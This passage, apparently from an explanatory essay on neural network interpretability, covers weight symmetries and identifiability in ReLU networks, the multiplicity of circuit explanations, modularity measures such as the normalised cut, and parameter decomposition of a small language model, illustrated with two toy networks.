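This applies beyond the example, because every hidden layer after the first receives ReLU activations, which are never negative. For that reason, Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks*, analyse networks with one hidden layer and non-negative inputs. They find that a neuron can be flipped if always-active neurons, like the counting neuron here, can compensate for the change. The weights don't need to have exact values for this to work, so a network with weights slightly different from A's also has a flipped partner.

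When inputs can take any value, flips are much rarer. In Ramakrishnan's example, three neurons with equal outgoing weights can flip together because their incoming weights, (1, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), add to zero. Slightly changing any one of these numbers would prevent the flip.

### Recovering the weights from the outputs

Weights are identifiable if the network's function determines them up to reordering and rescaling. It may seem hopeless to work out a network's weights from its outputs alone, but Rolnick and Körding (2019), in *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks*, showed that it is often possible. A ReLU network's output consists of flat pieces that meet at creases, and each crease marks the inputs at which some neuron switches on or off. Their method finds the creases and works backwards:

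1. Follow straight lines through the input space and note where the slope of the output changes.
2. Around each of these points, work out the direction in which the crease runs.
3. Check far away whether the crease is still straight. A crease from the first hidden layer never bends, while one from a later layer bends where it crosses the crease of an earlier neuron.
4. Calculate the first layer's weights from the positions of the straight creases, and later weights from how sharply the other creases bend.

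To try the idea on network A, we hold x2 at 0 and increase x1. The output is flat until x1 = 0, rises with slope 1 until x1 = 1, and then falls with slope −1. The slope changes by −2 at the second crease, which is the neuron's incoming weight, 1, multiplied by its outgoing weight, −2. Because of rescaling, we can learn only this product, not the individual weights. Network B has no crease at x1 = 1, so its output keeps rising and reaches 2 at x1 = 2, where A's output is 0.

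Rolnick and Körding recovered the first layer of networks with two, three and four layers, and the second layer of two-layer networks. Their proof also covers deeper layers, but only under certain conditions. For example, the creases of any two connected neurons have to cross somewhere, because the weight between the neurons is calculated from the bend where they cross.

Mathematicians have since asked which network designs have identifiable weights. Phuong and Lampert proved in 2020 that some weights are identifiable, at least among typical ones, in networks whose layers never get wider from input to output. Grigsby and colleagues covered networks whose hidden layers are all at least as wide as the input. Ramakrishnan presents the three-neuron example as a counterexample to a lemma in their proof, but in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, Grillo and Montúfar (2026) used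 their own framework to prove a more general result, which covers every design whose input and hidden layers are all at least two neurons wide.

The "most" in that title refers to network designs. For each design, Grillo and Montúfar prove that a region of weights is identifiable, though it could be a small part of all possible weights. They also prove that other regions contain networks with extra freedom even though no neuron can be removed. In experiments on networks with random weights, Grigsby and colleagues found that the chance of having no extra symmetries fell towards zero as networks got deeper, and rose towards one as the layers and the input got wider together.

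Depth also creates symmetries that a search within single layers would miss. Gegenfurtner and colleagues constructed networks in which each pair of neighbouring layers is identifiable on its own but the whole network is not. *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic* (2026) claims to give a complete set of symmetries for deep networks, including ones that span many layers.

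According to these results, a network's weights are less arbitrary than they look, but the results assume that we can measure the network's output for any input. Training compares the outputs with the right answers only on the training examples.

### A network that is part A and part B

A network with four hidden neurons has room for all the neurons of A and B at once. We can give A's neurons a share α of the output and B's neurons the rest:

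output = α·ReLU(x1 + x2) − 2α·ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) + (1 − α)·ReLU(x1 − x2) + (1 − α)·ReLU(x2 − x1).

Since A and B are both right in all four cases, this mixture is too, for every value of α. When both inputs are 0.5, A gives 1 and B gives 0, so the mixture gives α. How it responds to small changes in its inputs also depends on α.

The four neurons have the same activations and should get the same labels for every α, but their importance varies with α. The table shows the largest error on the four examples after ablating one neuron.

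| Neuron removed | α = 1 | α = 0.5 | α = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of inputs on | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Both on | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Only x1 on | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Only x2 on | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

The training data don't determine which neurons matter. Someone who ablated the neurons at α = 1 would conclude that the network counts its inputs and corrects the total when both are on, whereas at α = 0 they would conclude that it detects each input on its own.

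The mixture has 17 parameters: 8 incoming weights, 4 biases, 4 outgoing weights and an output bias. Grillo and Montúfar prove that the number of independent ways in which small changes to the weights can alter the function is at most the number of weights and biases minus the number of hidden neurons. Rescaling removes one for each hidden neuron, so this network has at most 17 − 4 = 13. Four examples can fix at most four of these, so if the network has all 13, training leaves at least nine undetermined, and the share α is only one of them.

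### The sceptical argument

A sceptic could use this example to argue that neurons have no meaning:

1. Many weight settings fit the training data equally well.
2. The neurons in those settings respond to different things.
3. A part of a network has a definite meaning only if the network's behaviour fixes that meaning.

Neurons would then have no definite meaning. A label such as "both inputs are on" would describe an accident of training. The argument would also apply to directions, since features from sparse autoencoders vary between runs too.

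All three premises are true of the running example in some sense. This leaves open how far they hold for networks that people train in practice, and whether the third is a reasonable demand.

### How much of the freedom matters

Much of the freedom in the first premise is only relabelling. A layer's 512 neurons can be listed in 512! orders, but they are the same neurons in each, so the arbitrary order is no reason to call them meaningless.

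The number of weights also exaggerates how much the data leave open. Maddox, Benton and Wilson (2020), in *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models*, count effective parameters instead. They measure how sharply the training loss curves along different directions in the space of weights, and add up

λ1/(λ1 + z) + λ2/(λ2 + z) + …,

where each λ is the curvature along one direction and z is a positive constant. A direction in which the loss rises steeply counts as almost 1, and a flat direction counts as 0. With z = 1 and curvatures of 100, 1 and 0, three weights amount to 0.99 + 0.5 + 0 = 1.49 effective parameters. When Maddox and colleagues moved the weights of trained networks along the flat directions, the predictions hardly changed, even for inputs that were not in the training data.

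Singular learning theory, developed by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, gives a similar count by measuring the volume of weight settings whose squared error is below some small limit. If the limit falls to a hundredth of its value, each independent quantity that the data fix must stay within a range ten times narrower, so the volume shrinks tenfold for each such quantity. A neuron that computes w·ReLU(u·x) for positive x has two weights, but only their product matters. The volume therefore shrinks tenfold instead of a hundredfold, and the two weights count as one.

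The mixture of A and B shows why a low count of effective parameters isn't a complete answer. The loss on the four examples is flat as α changes, so α adds nothing to the count. Yet moving α from 0 to 1 changes the output in the middle of the square from 0 to 1. One further example there would fix α. Large training sets contain many such examples, which helps explain why flat directions made so little difference to Maddox and colleagues' predictions. But those predictions were for inputs much like the training data.

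The remaining differences between networks that fit the same data can matter a great deal on less familiar inputs. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained networks that differed only in their random starting weights. The networks were about equally accurate on ordinary test data but not on data of a different kind. For instance, networks that detected eye disease varied more on images from a type of camera that was missing from the training data. The first premise therefore holds in a weaker form. Many truly different functions fit the data, but far fewer than the number of weights suggests.

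### Whether separate networks learn the same neurons

A setting that fits the data isn't necessarily one that training would reach. Many engineers use weight decay, a penalty on the sum of the squared weights, and this is enough to choose between A and B. Rescaling lets each neuron take its cheapest form, which costs 2·|v|·‖w‖, where v is the outgoing weight and ‖w‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared incoming weights. For all four neurons in the mixture, ‖w‖ is √2, or about 1.41. Leaving out the biases, the total for α between 0 and 1 is

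2 × 1.41 × (α + 2α + (1 − α) + (1 − α)) ≈ 5.66 + 2.83α.

The penalty is lowest at α = 0, so training with weight decay should favour network B over A or any mixture of them. Penalising the biases too would only increase A's penalty. This preference comes from the engineer's chosen penalty, not from the data, but anyone who trains with the same penalty will get the same preference.

When a network has surplus neurons, training can also make them near-copies of a few distinct ones. Mele and colleagues used one network, the teacher, to generate examples for a student with more neurons. In one experiment, the teacher had 2 hidden neurons and the student had 10. Training pushed the student's neurons towards forming groups, each made up of near-copies of one teacher neuron. However, the outgoing weights were fixed, so the student had fewer weights to adjust than an ordinary network of its size.

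Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, looked for matching neurons in image-recognition networks trained from different random weights. They ran the same pictures through each network and paired neurons across networks when their activations rose and fell together. Some neurons had a close partner in every network, while others had none. In some cases, a small group of neurons in one network carried the same information as a group in another, although no single neurons matched. These networks might therefore share a direction in activation space, which combines the activations of several neurons.

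We can also compare whole networks by averaging their weights. Suppose we average network A with a copy whose two neurons are in the opposite order. Both neurons in the average have a bias of −0.5 and an outgoing weight of −0.5, so the network computes −ReLU(x1 + x2 − 0.5). This is useless, because it gives −0.5 when one input is on and −1.5 when both are. If we put the neurons in the same order first, the average is network A again. Averaging A with B fails in either order, because their neurons don't correspond.

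In *Git Re-Basin*, Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2023) applied this to larger networks. They reordered the neurons of one network to match those of another from a separate training run, and found that a network with weights partway between the two could then perform about as well as either, especially if the layers were wide. Grigsby and colleagues take such results to suggest that separately trained networks may be close together once their neurons are reordered. This is good evidence that the networks are similar overall, but it doesn't show that each neuron in one has an exact match in the other.

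There are also clear cases of networks that learn different methods. The best known involves modular addition, which is addition on a clock face: on a 12-hour clock, 9 + 11 is 8. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, studied small transformers that had learned this for a clock with 59 hours. Earlier work by Nanda and colleagues had found a network that places each number at an angle on a circle and adds the angles, using the formula

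cos(a + b) = cos a · cos b − sin a · sin b

and its counterpart for the sine. This is the "clock" algorithm.

Zhong and colleagues found that other networks use a "pizza" algorithm, which averages the two positions on the circle. On a 12-hour face, the midpoint of 3 and 5 lies in the direction of 4, and twice 4 is 8. The midpoint of 9 and 11 lies in the direction of 10, and twice 10 is 20, which is also 8 on the clock. All pairs that add up to 8 have their midpoints on the line through 4 and 10, so the network can determine the answer from the line the midpoint falls on.

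The pizza algorithm works less well when the two numbers are nearly opposite each other on the clock. The midpoint between 1 and 7, for example, is the centre, which lies on every line and gives no information. A pizza network therefore gives less confident answers for such pairs, and it needs several circles with different spacings to compensate. A clock network does not have this problem. Zhong and colleagues could get either algorithm by changing the network's design, in particular how freely its attention to each number could vary.

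McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the apparently different solutions are versions of a single, more abstract algorithm. If so, the networks differ at the level of multiplying and averaging but agree at a higher level. The second premise therefore depends partly on how much detail a description includes, although Networks A and B have little in common at any level beyond the task itself.

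Researchers have recently found differences even between networks with the same design. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained 30 recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step, to report whether the number of 1s so far was odd. For a sequence of two digits, this is the "exactly one" task of networks A and B. All 30 networks were perfectly accurate. To find out which neurons carried the answer, the team recorded the activations of a set of neurons on one sequence, copied them into the network as it processed another, and checked whether the output followed the copied activations at least 90% of the time. The smallest set that worked had two neurons in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

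A count like this can exaggerate a difference, since two networks with success rates of 89% and 91% for the same pair of neurons would get different sizes. He and colleagues saw the size change within a single training run of one language model. At a threshold of 95%, it went from 2 to 3 and back while the model's accuracy stayed the same. The second premise is true of some neurons and some tasks, but it is too strong as a general claim because training repeatedly produces some of the same neurons.

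### What a part does in this network

The third premise is that a network's behaviour must determine what each part means. This would be a strange rule for other machines. Two watches can show the same time although one has a balance wheel and the other a quartz crystal, but the balance wheel still has a definite function, which we can find by opening the watch.

No experiment that uses only non-negative inputs and the networks' outputs can distinguish A from A′, but their internal activations can. When both inputs are on, the neuron that isn't counting has an activation of 1 in A and 0 in A′. So there is a definite answer to what that neuron responds to in a given network, regardless of how other networks work.

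He and colleagues put this on a mathematical footing. For any claim about how a network works, they define a quantity D*, which measures how much information each trial provides, on average, for distinguishing the actual network from the most similar one in which the claim is false. If δ is the acceptable chance of wrongly asserting the claim, a procedure that is certain to confirm the claim eventually needs on average at least

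ln(1/δ) / D*

trials. With δ = 0.05 and D* = 0.1, that is about 30 trials. If D* is zero, no number of trials is enough. One of their examples is a pair of small, noisy networks, one with feedback between its neurons and one without, whose outputs follow exactly the same probabilities at the time of measurement. Experiments on inputs and outputs at that time have a D* of zero. Recording one internal neuron gives odds of 20 to 1 for the right network after about 17 trials, and recording all four takes about four trials.

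The same approach works on real models, at least for some claims. In seven language models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion weights, He and colleagues confirmed 220 of 223 claims about which parts carry an answer or a refusal. Borderline claims need many more trials to confirm. If a set of parts beats the threshold by half as much, it needs about four times as many trials.

Intervening on neurons inside a network can still give misleading results. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, picked 12 neurons in a small language model that mattered for questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while doing the same to 12 random neurons had almost no effect. But when Yavuz replaced the neurons' activations with those from other capital-city questions, almost nothing changed, because the activations were nearly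 the same for every question. The neurons were acting more like a bias, which the rest of the model depends on but which carries no information about which capital is correct.

The reply to the sceptic's third premise therefore supports claims about selectivity and use in one network, but not claims about stability. It does not show that a task such as "exactly one input is on" has to involve a particular neuron. It also assumes that examining a network completely leads to one explanation.

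### Many explanations of one small network

Méloux and colleagues challenged that assumption with the XOR experiment described earlier, in which they found 85 working circuits with about 536 interpretations each. They knew every weight and could make any intervention, so the large number of explanations wasn't due to limited access to the network.

Their search for readings goes through a circuit layer by layer. For each neuron, it tries every way of dividing the activations into "on" and "off", and keeps those that make the neuron a logic gate acting on the neurons before it. In network A, for example, the counting neuron has activations of 0, 1 and 2. If "on" means anything above 0.5, the neuron stands for "at least one input is on". If it means anything above 1.5, the neuron stands for "both inputs are on".

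The second reading of the counting neuron fails at the next step because both hidden neurons would be off whether no input or one input is on, so no gate acting on them could give the different outputs these two cases need. The first reading works, but the output could then be either "the first neuron is on and the second is off" or "exactly one of the two neurons is on". These gates differ only when the first neuron is off and the second is on, which never happens in network A. A search like Méloux and colleagues' would count two readings.

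At least some of the 536 readings per circuit are of this kind. Méloux and colleagues list all 24 readings of one circuit, and several pairs assign the same gates to every neuron except the last. An intervention could choose between such readings. If we force network A's counting neuron to 0 and the other neuron to 1, the output is −2, which is off, so "the first is on and the second is off" is the better description. One may object that this combination never arises, so the network's response to it has no bearing on how the network normally works. But other pairs of readings differ more seriously. One first-layer neuron in the same circuit can be read as either "not both inputs are on" or "neither input is on", depending on where one draws the line between on and off.

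Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting from a possible algorithm and using interchange interventions to look for parts of the network that could carry it out. When network A runs with both inputs on, its "both are on" neuron has an activation of 1. If we then run it with only x1 on but set that neuron to 1, the output is 1 − 2 = −1, which counts as off. The algorithm "at least one is on, and not both" also gives off if we set its "both" step to true. The match is perfect if the network and the algorithm give the same result after every such swap.

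XOR has 56 logical formulas within the limits the team set. In the main example, the team tried only two by hand and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each formula. Across many networks, the median number of matches rose from 8 to 3,700 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match.

The team found that preferring simpler explanations did not single out one explanation in their experiments. They also doubt that one extra neuron is reason enough to reject a completely different explanation. A stricter rule might work better, such as requiring an explanation to account for everything in the network, including the parts it leaves out. Many of the 85 circuits would probably fail that test.

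Having several readings of the same network isn't necessarily a problem. Méloux and colleagues point out that the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics describe the world in terms of different basic quantities but make the same predictions. Physicists use whichever is more convenient. The comparison is imperfect because those two formulations can be translated into each other, while only some readings of a network can. For example, a neuron can't stand for both "neither is on" and "not both are on" under a single definition of "on".

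### From toy networks to language models

Méloux and colleagues left open whether the problem persists in large models, and several research groups studied this question in 2026. Yavuz started from a demonstration in Cammarata's essay. The language model Qwen3-32B answers "Scar" to a riddle about *The Lion King*. When a group of 18 neurons is removed, it answers "Simba", the character it presumably had to identify first. The demonstration shows that the group matters, but removing a smaller or completely different group might have had the same effect.

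Yavuz tested this in three smaller models with 1 to 1.7 billion weights, using questions that need two steps, such as the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and set their activations to the values they had when the model answered only the first step. This made the model prefer the intermediate answer (France) to the final one (Paris) in 28 of 32 cases. Randomly chosen neurons never had this effect. Twelve neurons have 4,096 subsets, few enough to test every one. On the *Lion King* question, producing the effect took 4 neurons in one model and 7 and 8 in the other two.

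In 17 of the 28 successful cases, two subsets with no neuron in common each changed the preference. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model's original preference was weaker, and in 4 of the 13 where it was stronger. Yavuz chose the dividing line between weaker and stronger after seeing some of the results, so the pattern needs confirming. It makes sense, though, because a weaker preference takes less to overturn, so more subsets will be able to do it.

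Two sufficient groups can give compatible explanations. The students Mele and colleagues trained had several copies of each teacher neuron. If two neurons both carry the information "Simba", either might be enough to change the answer, and both have the same definite meaning. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) supports this view for models with up to 1.4 billion weights. It found that circuits with different parts were functionally interchangeable, and that the method for finding circuits picks one of them when the inputs vary.

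*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) gives a less reassuring reason for the abundance of circuits. A model with 100 parts has about 10³⁰ subsets of parts. If each part adds something to the score of an answer, many subsets with little overlap will have nearly the same total because there are so many of them. The model's answer only requires the total to be high enough, so all of these subsets will reproduce it. In that case, the fact that a circuit reproduces the model's answers is weak evidence that the model uses it to arrive at them.

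The number of explanations also depends on the size of the parts being studied. He et al. examined attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens, in six models with GPT-2 small's architecture. The task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the answer is Mary. Each model has 144 heads, which form 10,296 possible pairs. In each of the five models that differed only in random seed, exactly one pair was enough to carry the answer. GPT-2 small itself needed three heads.

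Explanations built from larger parts of a network may be more uniform but less informative. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compared circuits made of whole components, such as a full layer of neurons, with circuits made of single neurons. The component circuits were consistent, but unrelated tasks shared largely the same layers, so the circuits revealed little about any one task. The neuron circuits were specific to their tasks but varied too much to describe a task in general.

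## Dividing a trained network into modules

A single neuron may be too small a unit to have a clear meaning. Groups of neurons or weights might be easier to interpret if each group had its own job, as a fuel pump does in an engine. Such groups are called modules, but people use the word in two senses.

A structural module is a group of neurons with strong connections to one another and weak connections to the rest of the network. A functional module does one identifiable job, so removing it impairs that job and little else. Structural modules can be found from the weights alone, but finding functional ones requires running the network and altering parts of it.

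### Why connections don't settle the job

In network B, the hidden neuron ReLU(x1 − x2) is a functional module because, without it, the network gives the wrong answer when only x1 is on and the right answer in the other three cases. The other hidden neuron has the same role for x2. But neither is a structural module, because both connect to both inputs and to the output, with weights of the same size.

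Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, measured this kind of structure with a quantity from graph theory, the normalised cut. For a division of the neurons into groups X1 to Xk,

n-cut = W(X1, rest)/vol(X1) + … + W(Xk, rest)/vol(Xk).

W(X, rest) is the total size of the weights on connections that lead out of group X. The volume, vol(X), is the sum of the sizes of all the weights at each neuron in the group, so it counts a connection inside the group twice, once for each end. Each fraction is the share of a group's connection weight that leads outside, and dividing the n-cut by k gives the average share. A value of 0 would mean the groups are completely separate.

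If we count the inputs and the output as neurons, as Filan and colleagues do, the best division of network B into two groups has an n-cut of 3/5 + 3/7 ≈ 1.03. About half of the connection weight runs between the two groups, and six divisions tie for best.

Suppose we multiply the first hidden neuron's incoming weights by 10 and divide its outgoing weight by 10, then do the opposite for the second hidden neuron. The network's output stays the same for every input, but the n-cut of the best division falls to about 0.02. The network now seems to consist of two almost separate modules, one containing both inputs and the first hidden neuron, the other containing the second hidden neuron and the output. Yet neither group has gained a new function, and it's hard to say what the second group's function would be. Weight decay makes such lopsided weights unlikely in practice, because smaller weights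 would produce the same output.

The n-cut also does not depend on the signs of the weights or on the biases. If we change both −1 weights in network B to 1, the n-cut stays the same, but the network now outputs twice the number of inputs that are on.

### Grouping neurons by their connections

Neurons in the same layer don't connect to each other, so a search for tightly connected groups within a layer would find nothing. Watanabe, Hiramatsu and Kashino (2017), in *Modular Representation of Layered Neural Networks*, looked instead for neurons with similar connections to the layers before and after. Their method has four steps:

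1. Train the network with a penalty on the total size of the weights, which pushes unnecessary weights towards zero.
2. Count each weight above a chosen size as a connection and ignore the others.
3. Within each layer, find groups of neurons that tend to have the same connections.
4. Draw a single link between two groups in neighbouring layers if enough of their neurons connect.

The third step uses a statistical model. The probability that a neuron belongs to group c is proportional to

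πc × (product of τc,i over its incoming connections) × (product of τ′c,j over its outgoing connections).

Here πc is the share of the layer's neurons in group c, τc,i is the chance that a connection into the group comes from neuron i, and τ′c,j is the chance that a connection out of the group goes to neuron j. The program alternates between estimating these numbers from the current groups and reassigning neurons to groups.

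Watanabe and colleagues tested the method on a case where they knew the correct division. They generated data from three separate networks with 15 inputs and 15 outputs each, merged the data, and trained a single network with 45 neurons per layer on all of it. The method divided the trained network into the three original parts. They then repeated the test with links added between the three original networks. The division remained almost correct with up to seven links, but not with eight or more.

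With real data, it is harder to tell what the groups mean. Watanabe and colleagues trained a network on statistics for 1,905 municipalities in Japan. One output group contained births, deaths, marriages, divorces, unemployment and industrial workers, which the network predicted from a group of inputs that included the numbers of households and people moving away. These numbers are all larger in larger towns, so the group might reflect little more than population. Watanabe and colleagues acknowledge that what people learn from the groups depends on the analyst as well as the data, and that they had no statistical test for whether a group is real.

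The method can also miss differences in function. The two hidden neurons in network B have the same connections, so the method would group them together, although they are never active at the same time.

### Comparing a network with its own shuffled weights

Filan and colleagues divided trained networks into groups of neurons using spectral clustering, which represents each neuron as a point, places strongly connected neurons close together, and then divides the points into clusters. Any network with some large and some small weights can be divided into groups that look fairly separate, so they compared each trained network with copies whose weights they had randomly shuffled within each layer. The copies have the same weights but not the arrangement that training produced.

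An early version of this work, *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), shows how large the effect is. Its networks had four hidden layers of 256 neurons each, and pruning, a final phase of training, set 90% of the weights to zero. Some were also trained with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. The table gives the average share of connection weight that leads out of a group when the program divides a network into four groups.

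| Training data | Dropout | Trained network | Shuffled copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | No | 50% | 51% |
| Handwritten digits | Yes | 46% | 51% |
| Pictures of clothing | No | 47% | 50% |
| Pictures of clothing | Yes | 43% | 50% |
| Small photographs | No | 52% | 50% |
| Small photographs | Yes | 46% | 50% |
| Random images with random labels | No | 47% | 50% |

Most of the trained networks were more modular than their shuffled copies, often more modular than all 320. But even in the best case, 43% of the connection weight led out of its group. The paper describes the networks as "rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

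The networks in the last row of the table had memorised arbitrary labels for 3,000 images of random noise, yet they were as modular as the networks trained on images of clothing without dropout. When a network couldn't learn the random labels, its n-cut was usually no lower than that of its shuffled copies. So modular structure comes from learning, but it can develop even when the task has no meaningful sub-tasks for the modules to perform.

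Another experiment supports a connection between modularity and function. Filan and colleagues trained networks on pictures that showed two digits side by side. In one version, the network had to add the digits and give the last digit of the sum, so it could process each half separately before combining the results. In the other, both halves showed the same digit, and the network only had to name it. Relative to their shuffled copies, the networks that added were more modular than those that named the digit, but their n-cuts were no lower.

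The results for other designs were mixed. Large networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, were reliably more modular than 99 of 100 shuffled copies. A mid-sized convolutional network usually was not, unless its training included both pruning and dropout.

### Removing a group of neurons

In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) tested whether structural clusters also have functions. They divided each cluster by layer, ablated each resulting group, and compared the damage with that from ablating 19 random groups of the same size in the same layer. A group is important to the network if ablating it does more damage than ablating the random groups.

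The clustering found more highly important groups than chance would produce, but the typical group was often no more important than a random one. Hod and colleagues scored each group as 2x/(x + μ), where x is the damage from ablating it and μ is the average damage from ablating the random groups. A score of 1 means that x equals μ. For clusters based on the weights of the whole network, the average score was 1.21 in a network trained on ImageNet, which corresponds to an x of about 1.5μ. In a similar network trained on small photographs, the average was 0.68, which corresponds to an x of about 0.5μ.

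If a cluster had a specific function, ablating it might also affect some classes much more than others. This happened in almost none of the networks, and in many of them the damage was spread more evenly over the classes than when the team ablated random groups. The evidence for shared features was stronger. When a program generated an image to activate a whole group as strongly as possible, clusters often reached higher activation than random groups. This fits the results for single neurons, which can be selective for a feature such as snow without being selective for one class.

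An unimportant group might still have a function, since another part of the network could do the same job. A more serious problem, which Hod and colleagues point out, is that their tests can't identify what a group does, even when it is both important and coherent. In *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks*, a doctoral thesis that includes this work, Filan (2024) concludes that some, but not all, of the groups that clustering finds are important and coherent. Clustering is therefore better at suggesting which parts of a network to study than at showing what those parts do.

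### Finding the weights that do a job

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, started with a function the network performs and looked for the weights responsible for it. They argue that neurons are the wrong units for this search, because two calculations can use the same neuron with different weights.

The method leaves the trained weights unchanged and learns a mask that keeps some weights and sets the others to zero. At the start, each weight has a 90% chance of being kept. The mask is then trained on one task with a penalty for keeping weights, so weights the task doesn't need become less likely to be kept. The mask can't rescale weights, because that could create a calculation the network had not learned.

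They used this to look for two properties of a modular system, which should use different weights for different jobs (specialisation) and the same weights whenever a job recurs (reuse). In one experiment, a network learned to add or multiply two-digit numbers and keep the last two digits of the result, with an extra input indicating which operation to use. The masks for adding and multiplying shared many weights near the inputs and outputs but fewer in between, which suggests some specialisation.

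To test reuse, they trained a network to compute a + b and c + d, with separate inputs and outputs for the two sums. One set of weights for addition could in principle serve both. They fed in one pair at a time so that the sums would not interfere. The table gives the accuracy of an ordinary feedforward network when different sets of weights are kept.

| Weights kept | a + b | c + d |
|---|---|---|
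| All | 100% | 100% |
| Only those in the mask for a + b | 100% | 1% |
| All except those in the mask for a + b | 20% | 94% |

Guessing would be right 1% of the time, so the weights that compute a + b are useless for c + d. Nearly everything needed for c + d is in the rest of the network, which means the network had learned addition twice, once for each sum. A recurrent network split even more cleanly, with 2% and 100% in the last row.

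Csordás and colleagues suggest that sharing is hard because the network would have to bring both pairs to the same place, in the same form, and then send each answer to the right output. An ordinary network has no separate mechanism for this, so it must use the same weights that transform the data. Learning a second addition routine seems to be easier for these networks than reusing the first.

The same team found weights in image networks that mattered almost only for one class. Without the airplane weights, the network tended to mistake airplanes for birds and ships, which often have blue backgrounds too. So networks can have functional modules, but finding one for addition doesn't show that the network uses it whenever it adds.

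Finding a mask that performs a calculation doesn't prove that the full network performs it, because the search over masks could find a calculation that the full network doesn't use. *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* cites work by Ramanujan and colleagues, who found subnetworks that classify images well inside networks with random weights. The last row of the table shows that the full network does use the weights in the mask for a + b, since removing them breaks a + b and leaves c + d almost intact.

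### Splitting weights into simple pieces

To use a mask, you must already know which job to look for. Parameter decomposition instead tries to split all the weights into parts without naming any jobs in advance. It writes each weight matrix, the table of weights between two layers, as a sum of rank-one pieces:

W = u1v1ᵀ + u2v2ᵀ + …

Each piece measures how far the incoming activations x point in the direction v and outputs that amount in the direction u, so its contribution is (v·x)u. Unlike a mask, this method can split a single weight between several pieces.

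There are endless ways to write a matrix as such a sum, so the method needs a rule for choosing one. The incoming weights of network B are a small enough case to compare three options:

- One piece for the whole matrix, which measures x1 − x2 and passes it to the first hidden neuron, and its negative to the second.
- One piece per hidden neuron, with that neuron's incoming weights.
- One piece per input, with the weights that lead out of that input.

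A good decomposition should need few pieces for any particular input. Pieces are unneeded if we can remove any combination of them without changing the output for that input. The table shows how many pieces are needed in each case.

| Inputs on | Whole matrix | One per neuron | One per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x1 only | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x2 only | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 2 |

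When both inputs are on, the two pieces in the last column cancel. Removing both leaves the output at 0, which is correct, but removing only one changes it to 1. Someone who only tested removing both together would wrongly conclude that neither does anything.

The first two options need the same number of pieces, but the single piece for the whole matrix has two functions. It activates one neuron when x1 − x2 is positive and the other when it is negative. We can discourage this by penalising pieces that are needed often. Suppose a piece needed for n of N inputs gets a penalty of (n/N)·log2(1 + n). The penalty is then 0.79 for the single piece and 0.5 in total for the two neuron pieces. In this network, the method would choose individual neurons as the pieces, but in others the best pieces could be spread over many neurons.

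### A language model in ten thousand pieces

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied this idea to a whole language model for the first time. The model is small, with four layers and 67 million weights. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition, repeats the following steps:

1. Represent each of the model's 24 main weight matrices as a sum of rank-one pieces plus a remainder, so that everything adds up to the original weights.
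2. For each token, have a second network estimate the importance g of every piece. A value of 1 means the piece must stay, and 0 means it can go.
3. Multiply each piece by a number between g and 1. An important piece stays as it is, while an unimportant one can be weakened by any amount or removed.
4. Choose these numbers at random in some runs. In others, have an adversary search for the combination that changes the model's predictions most.
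5. Adjust the pieces and the importance estimates to keep the predictions close to the original ones, with penalties for high importance, for pieces that are needed often, and for a large remainder.

The main difference from earlier versions is that an adversary chooses what to remove. If two pieces cancel, as in the last column of the table above, random removals may weaken both only a little, whereas an adversary searches for the combination that does the most harm.

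Bushnaq and colleagues started with 38,912 pieces, of which about 10,000 remained in use. On average, each token required 205 of them, about 2%. Keeping only the pieces with an importance above 0.1 raised the model's loss from 2.71 to 2.95. The original model had reached that level after about 11% of its training, so the explanation leaves out a good deal of what it learned later.

The decomposition only partly meets the requirement that unneeded pieces can be removed in any combination. After the adversary had searched for 20 steps, the gap between the new and original predictions was 0.83, where 0 means identical predictions. After 160 steps it was 25, and the team says the decomposition is "clearly not at all robust" to a search that long. They also argue that complete robustness might not be desirable, because an adversary can combine thousands of tiny changes that would never otherwise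 occur together.

### Comparison with transcoders

A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts a layer's output from the layer's input instead of rebuilding the same activations, so it can replace the layer. Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four of the model's neuron layers with transcoders and compared the resulting loss with the loss when using their own pieces. For the same number of active parts, their pieces raised the loss less than the transcoders did, under three ways of counting parts.

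Much of this advantage came from the training objective. The pieces had been trained to preserve the model's final predictions, while the transcoders had been trained to reproduce each layer's activations. When both were trained on the same objective, the pieces no longer outperformed the transcoders on every measure. They were still more robust when the team tested them on an objective not used in training.

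The pieces were about as easy to interpret as the better transcoder features. To test this, the team gave a language model several texts for which a piece was important and one for which it wasn't, and asked it to pick the odd one out. The pieces scored well only when the team ignored importances below 0.1, on the grounds that these contribute little to the network's predictions.

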